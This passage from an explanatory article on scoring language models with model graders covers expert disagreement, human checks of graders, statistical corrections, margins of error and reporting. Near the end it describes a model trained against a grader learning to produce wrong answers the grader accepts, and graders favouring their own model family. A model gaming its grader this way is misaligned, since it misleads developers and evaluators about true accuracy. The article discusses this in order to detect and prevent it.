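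An author can fix that by adding the missing facts, but most of the disagreement would remain, because these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians wouldn't help much, since differences between individuals accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Some of the rest may come from physicians judging the same case inconsistently. In a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

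Borgohain and Mariathas rightly conclude that disagreement among experts limits how well any grader can score, but the limit is higher than the rate at which experts agree with one another. If 80% of physicians would say that a response meets a criterion, two physicians chosen at random will agree only 68% of the time. A grader that always gives the majority verdict will agree with a random physician 80% of the time, and with the majority of a large panel every time. A model grader can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without having more expertise. In a study of legal research, model graders reached a κ of 0.71 to 0.73 and attorneys only 0.64. Nagl makes the related objection that the study compared the models' verdicts with the majority of three attorneys, but each attorney's verdicts with another attorney's.

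Larger panels give a better reference. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays in 1968, the reliability of one professor's grades was only 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If r is the reliability of one grader, the average of k graders has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which gives 0.81 for three professors and 0.96 for all 17, the figure the study found. HealthBench had only two physicians for 94% of its cases, so when they split there was no majority to compare a grader with. A team would learn more about its grader from ten experts on 100 responses than from two experts on 500.

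Averaging works if the experts are all trying to measure the same thing and make different mistakes, but not if they hold different positions that are each defensible. Nagl describes a Thai study of bar exam essays in which three examiners interpreted an unclear grading rule differently. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores in or near the majority's range, so they would rate as excellent on agreement with the majority. But none of the 26 reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible.

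When competent experts disagree about a criterion, the "ground truth" is the range of answers they would accept, and a single verdict misrepresents it. If experts are evenly divided and the rubric records only one side's verdict, a higher score on that criterion shows only that a model's answers match that side more often. The rubric can instead give credit for either position, or the team can drop the criterion or mark it as disputed, as with gold answers.

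## Testing the grader and reporting the score

A model grader's verdicts are estimates of what careful people would decide, so a team should compare them with human verdicts before it publishes a score. Someone else's test of the same grader is a weak substitute, because a model that matches names and dates almost perfectly may do much worse with different questions and rules, or with responses from a model it hasn't graded before.

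### Comparing the grader with people

The team first draws responses at random from every model in the comparison, making sure to include both easy and hard questions. Two people separately grade each response using the question, the gold answer and the rules. They don't see the grader's verdict, which could sway them, and they discuss their differences only afterwards. If they differ often, the rules are probably unclear, and the team should fix them before it attributes errors to the grader.

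The team then calculates the grader's sensitivity, s, which is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, c, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. A single rate of agreement would not show whether the grader's errors raise or lower the score.

A strong model gives few wrong answers on which to test the grader. If the model is right 95% of the time, 200 random responses will include only about ten wrong ones. Even if the grader rejects all ten, its true specificity could be as low as 74%. But accepting a quarter of the wrong answers would raise such a model's score by only about one point, so for strong models the team should worry more about right answers that the grader rejects.

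Next, someone reads every response that the grader and the people scored differently. The grader may have misapplied a rule, but the people may also have made a mistake, the gold answer may be wrong, or a valid synonym may be missing from the list. Only a misapplied rule calls for new grading instructions.

After changing the instructions, the team has to test the grader on new responses, because the team fitted the new wording to the old ones. Suppose the original grader makes 12 errors on 200 responses and the revised grader makes 2 on the same 200. If the revised grader then makes 8 errors on 200 new responses, the team should publish an error rate of about 4%.

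Before grading by hand, the team can find doubtful cases with little effort by running the grader several times on each response, as Haas and colleagues did with SimpleQA's grader, and reading the responses with the most divided verdicts. One of their cases was a question about how many stars an hour the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify by 1913. The gold answer is 200, and a model answered 180.

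At the $2.60 per 1,000 verdicts estimated earlier, ten rounds on 1,000 responses would cost $26. But this search misses any mistake the grader makes in all ten rounds, so it can't replace the random sample. The doubtful cases also shouldn't count towards s and c, because they are harder to grade than typical responses.

### How grading errors move a score

If a model's true accuracy is a, the grader accepts a share s of its right answers and a share 1 − c of its wrong ones. The observed score is therefore

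observed = s × a + (1 − c)(1 − a).

Solving this for a gives the corrected accuracy:

a = (observed + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

With an observed score of 60%, s = 0.95 and c = 0.85, the corrected accuracy is 0.45 / 0.80, or 56.25%. Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model graders.

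The same grader can flatter a weak model and penalise a strong one:

| True accuracy | Observed score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31% | +11 |
| 50% | 55% | +5 |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 87% | −3 |
| 100% | 95% | −5 |

A weak model gives many wrong answers, so the grader has many chances to accept one by mistake. For a strong model, the grader's main error is rejecting right answers. The two kinds of error cancel out when true accuracy equals (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + (1 − s)), which is 75% here. The errors also shrink the score gap between any two models by a fifth, because the observed score rises by only 0.8 points for each point of true accuracy.

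The size of the correction depends on the grader. A good matcher makes one or two errors per 100 short answers. With s and c both at 0.985, the correction only changes an observed 60% to 60.3%. It matters far more for judges that don't see a gold answer and for criteria on which experts disagree.

The formula can give impossible results. If the observed score is 10% and c is 0.85, the corrected accuracy is −6.25%. A negative value may be due to chance in a small sample, or the grader may be stricter with this model than with the models used to estimate c.

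The way the team draws the sample can also bias the estimates. Suppose the grader in the example accepts 600 of 1,000 responses, and people check 100 of the accepted and 100 of the rejected ones. This sample gives too much weight to the rejected responses. Calculated directly from those 200, s would be about 0.93 and c about 0.89, and the "corrected" score would be 60%, the same as the uncorrected one. The team can avoid this by sampling at random from all 1,000 responses, or by weighting each checked response by the number it represents (six for an accepted one and four for a rejected one).

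### The margin of error

Even with a perfect grader, a score depends on which questions happen to be in the test. If a model is right on a share p of n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

A score of 55% on 1,000 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the same score on it has a margin of about 7 points. These margins describe how well the score predicts performance on other questions of the same kind, assuming the test questions are a fair sample of that kind.

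Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Comparing two models takes a separate calculation. On SimpleQA Verified, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 55.3% of the 1,000 questions correctly and OpenAI's o3 answered 51.6%. If the models had taken different sets of questions, the margin on the 3.7-point difference would be 4.4 points, too wide to say which was better. But they answered the same questions, and those that both got right or both got wrong say nothing about which is better. If exactly one of the models is right on a share d of the questions, the margin on the difference is roughly

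1.96 × √(d / n).

If d is 20%, the margin is 2.8 points and Gemini's lead is probably real. If it is 40%, the margin is 3.9 points and the lead could be chance. Nobody can work out d from the two published scores, so evaluators should report the margin on the difference or release the grades for each question.

### Why corrected scores are less certain

A corrected score has a wider margin because s and c are themselves estimates from a limited number of human grades. Lee and colleagues give this formula for the variance (slightly simplified):

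[o(1 − o)/n + (1 − a)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + a² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)².

Here o is the observed score on n responses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that people have graded. The margin is 1.96 times the square root. With 1,000 responses and 100 human grades of each kind, the corrected score of 56.25% has a margin of about 6 points, twice that of the raw 60%. Quadrupling the human grades from 200 to 800 reduces the margin to about 4.5 points.

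The raw score's narrower margin is misleading because it is centered on the wrong number. In Lee and colleagues' simulations of a weaker grader (s = 0.9, c = 0.7), the ordinary 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the interval around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

The team could simply report the human grades. In the example above, 200 human grades alone would give a margin of about 7 points, hardly worse than the 6 points from the correction. Lee and colleagues calculated that if s and c are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 for the correction to beat human grades alone, even with unlimited automatic grades. They tested seven graders on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous replies. None met this condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1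 mini did meet it on an easier benchmark.

### When a grader is better at judging one model than another

Estimating s and c once and using them for every model saves money on human grades, but it works only if the grader is equally accurate on all the models. Suppose two models are both right half the time, but one writes more convincingly when it is wrong, so c is 0.85 for the plain writer and 0.70 for the persuasive one. With s at 0.95 for both, they score 55% and 62.5%. Correcting both scores with the plain writer's values gives 50% and 59.4%, which widens the false gap from 7.5 points to 9.4.

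Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger distortions in real data. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions, where each model's true accuracy was known. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
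| Correction with the same s and c for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Correction with separate s and c | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ (explained below) | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the shared correction turned a small lead for Gemma into a very large one for Qwen, with a 95% interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. Separate corrections avoided this error, but their interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8, too wide to show which model was better.

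Fiedler's main warning sign is a low Youden's J, which is s + c − 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. The correction divides by J, so a low value magnifies any error in s and c. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's responses and only 0.09 for Gemma's. A formula can't correct for a grader that poor, and the right response is to make a weaker claim or find a better grader.

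The mathematics result is more worrying in practice because the grader statistics looked fairly good. J was moderate for both models (0.40 and 0.52), and the difference could have been chance. Yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the two models were practically tied. These graders were far weaker than a good matcher, whose J on short answers is around 0.97, so errors this large are unlikely in simple answer matching. But much smaller errors can change a close ranking, so the human sample should include responses from every model being ranked.

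### Combining a few human grades with many automatic ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the score without estimating s and c. It takes the grader's score on all the responses and adds the average difference between the human and automatic grades (human minus automatic) on the responses people checked.

For example, a grader accepts 60% of 1,000 responses. People check a random 200 of these and accept 55%, while the grader accepted 59% of the same 200. The grader's rate was four points too high on the sample, so the estimate for the whole set is 60 − 4 = 56%.

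A refinement from 2024, called PPI++, decides how far to rely on the grader. Its estimate is

human score on the sample + λ × (grader's score on everything − grader's score on the sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader. The method uses the λ that makes the margin smallest. With the s and c used above, λ would be about 0.8, and the estimate would be 55 + 0.8 × 1 = 55.8%. As the grader gets worse, λ falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the one from the human grades alone, whereas the correction with s and c becomes unstable.

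In this example the margin is about 5 points, compared with 7 for the 200 human grades alone. Reaching 5 points without the automatic grades would take about 200 more human grades. At a minute each and $50 an hour, 200 human grades cost $167 per model, or $333 if two people grade every response.

The method needs a separate human-graded sample for each model, and the sample has to resemble the full set. Lee and colleagues simulated a test on which the model was right half the time, with human-graded samples on which it was right between 25% and 75% of the time. This mismatch biased prediction-powered inference but not the correction with s and c, as long as the grader made errors at the same rates in both sets. A team that can draw new random samples of each model's answers should usually choose PPI++, but one that has only an old human-graded set, perhaps one full of difficult cases, may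 prefer the correction with s and c.

The standard version also assumes that earlier results don't influence which responses people grade. That assumption fails when a leaderboard keeps sending people the closest matches. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings built this way.

### When to repeat a run

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so some evaluators run every question several times and average the results. Suppose a model always gets the same 450 of 1,000 questions right, always gets another 350 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 200 right. Its average score is 55%, but a single run can land 1.4 points above or below that, and two runs can differ by two points.

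Averaging five runs reduces this noise from 1.4 points to 0.6, which helps a developer who wants to know whether a small change to a model improved its score on these questions. But even unlimited runs would narrow the overall margin only from 3.1 to 2.8 points, because the model would still be answering the same 1,000 questions. New questions are a better use of the money if the aim is to estimate general ability.

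Repeated runs are most useful on small tests. With 50 questions and the same model, the noise in a single run is about 6 points. Rewording the questions can also show when a model answers one wording reliably but fails on another, which identical runs can't reveal. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, used up to ten rewordings for each of 222 questions, which came to 2,131 prompts per model. Another 14 questions had no acceptable rewording.

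A test of consistency has to repeat its prompts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when a model had to be right on every repeat and every variant in a family. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*.

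Arithmetic explains part of a fall like this. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four attempts in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row only 61% of the time. For a business that runs the same task thousands of times without checking the output, the relevant score is the one that requires every attempt to be right.

The exam probably overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if a failure would look absurd and at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. With only 136 families, the margin of error on the 92.4% score is about 4 percentage points, so the ranking of models near the top could easily change.

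### Graders that favour their own family

A company that grades its own models with its own grader may get scores that favour them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, every medical grader ranked its own answers higher than outside graders did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the graders were probably responding to a familiar style or way of reasoning.

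The preference can extend to related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders gave higher scores to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral graders did not. Llama 3 8B marked its own responses down. Gemma 4 was another exception in Fiedler's results. Its raw biology scores put Qwen 11.5 points ahead of Gemma 3, an older model from the same family as the grader, when Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points ahead.

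A grader that gives its own answers high scores isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the grader's scores for its own responses with independent gold judgments of them, and counts only the difference as favouritism. The human sample makes this comparison possible for any evaluation. If a grader is lenient with its own family, c will be lower for those models. At a true accuracy of 50%, a fall in c from 0.85 to 0.80 adds 2.5 points to the score.

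Gold answers may not stop graders from favouring particular models. The matchers that Chandak and colleagues tested showed no favouritism on short answers, but *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested graders that can process images as well as text, found some even when the graders had reference answers. A single name or number probably leaves less room for a preference than a longer response does.

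The simplest precaution is to use a grader from a company whose models aren't being tested. If every strong grader is also being tested, the team can grade the responses with several and see if the conclusions change. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that combines three graders, repeated its scoring with each grader alone. The comparisons between models changed little relative to the variation between repeated runs. This is reassuring, though the check wouldn't reveal a bias that all three graders share.

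### When the grader or the models change

Replacing the grader can change a model's score even when the model hasn't changed. If a new version of the grader raises c from 0.85 to 0.95, the score of a model with a true accuracy of 50% falls from 55% to 50%. On a chart of progress over time, this would look like a decline.

The team should therefore record the exact version of the grader, as Haas and colleagues did with the version of GPT-4.1 dated April 14, 2025. They used that grader for both the old and new versions of SimpleQA, so a change of grader couldn't explain any difference between the scores. Companies eventually withdraw old models, which can make a result impossible to repeat. Chandak and colleagues point out that graders with downloadable weights avoid this problem, and they set their graders' randomness setting to zero to reduce variation.

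If the team has to switch graders, it can run the new one on the responses people have already graded and recalculate s and c without paying for more human grading. It should also keep every tested model's original responses, so that it can regrade them all and publish a comparable series of scores.

Training a model to get higher marks from a grader creates a different problem, because it rewards wrong answers that the grader accepts as well as right answers. The model can learn to produce more of both, so c falls and the earlier test of the grader no longer applies. If the observed score rises from 60% to 70% during training while true accuracy stays at 56.25% and s at 0.95, the developer sees a ten-point improvement but not the fall in c from 0.85 to 0.62.

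Having people grade the newest model's responses would expose this. A second grader that wasn't used in training also helps, though it may share some of the first grader's weaknesses. A published score can also tempt people to game the grader deliberately, so someone should read a sample of the top-scoring models' responses before announcing a ranking.

### What a published result should state

Fiedler offers a reporting checklist, as do Bean and colleagues. The checklist below draws on both and adds points from the rest of the process. Its entries are invented for the example of 1,000 questions.

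| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 short-answer questions, version 1.2, with the mix of subjects |
| Gold answers | Two people answered each question separately; a recheck of 200 suggests that 3% are wrong |
| Tested models | Exact versions and settings, no web access, one run per question |
| Failed responses | Empty or cut-off responses count as wrong; 0.4% of the total |
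| Grader | Exact version, full instructions, randomness set to zero |
| Possible conflicts | The grader's developer has no model in the test; no tested model is known to have trained against this grader |
| Human check of the grader | Two people graded 200 fresh random responses from each model without seeing its verdicts |
| Grader's accuracy | s = 0.95 and c = 0.85, with margins, for each model separately; agreement between the two people |
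| Score | 60% raw; 56% after correction with PPI++, give or take 5 points |
| What the margin covers | The choice of questions and the size of the human sample, but not wrong gold answers |
| Comparisons | The difference between two models on the same questions, with its own margin |
| Records | Responses and grades for every question, except for a private set |
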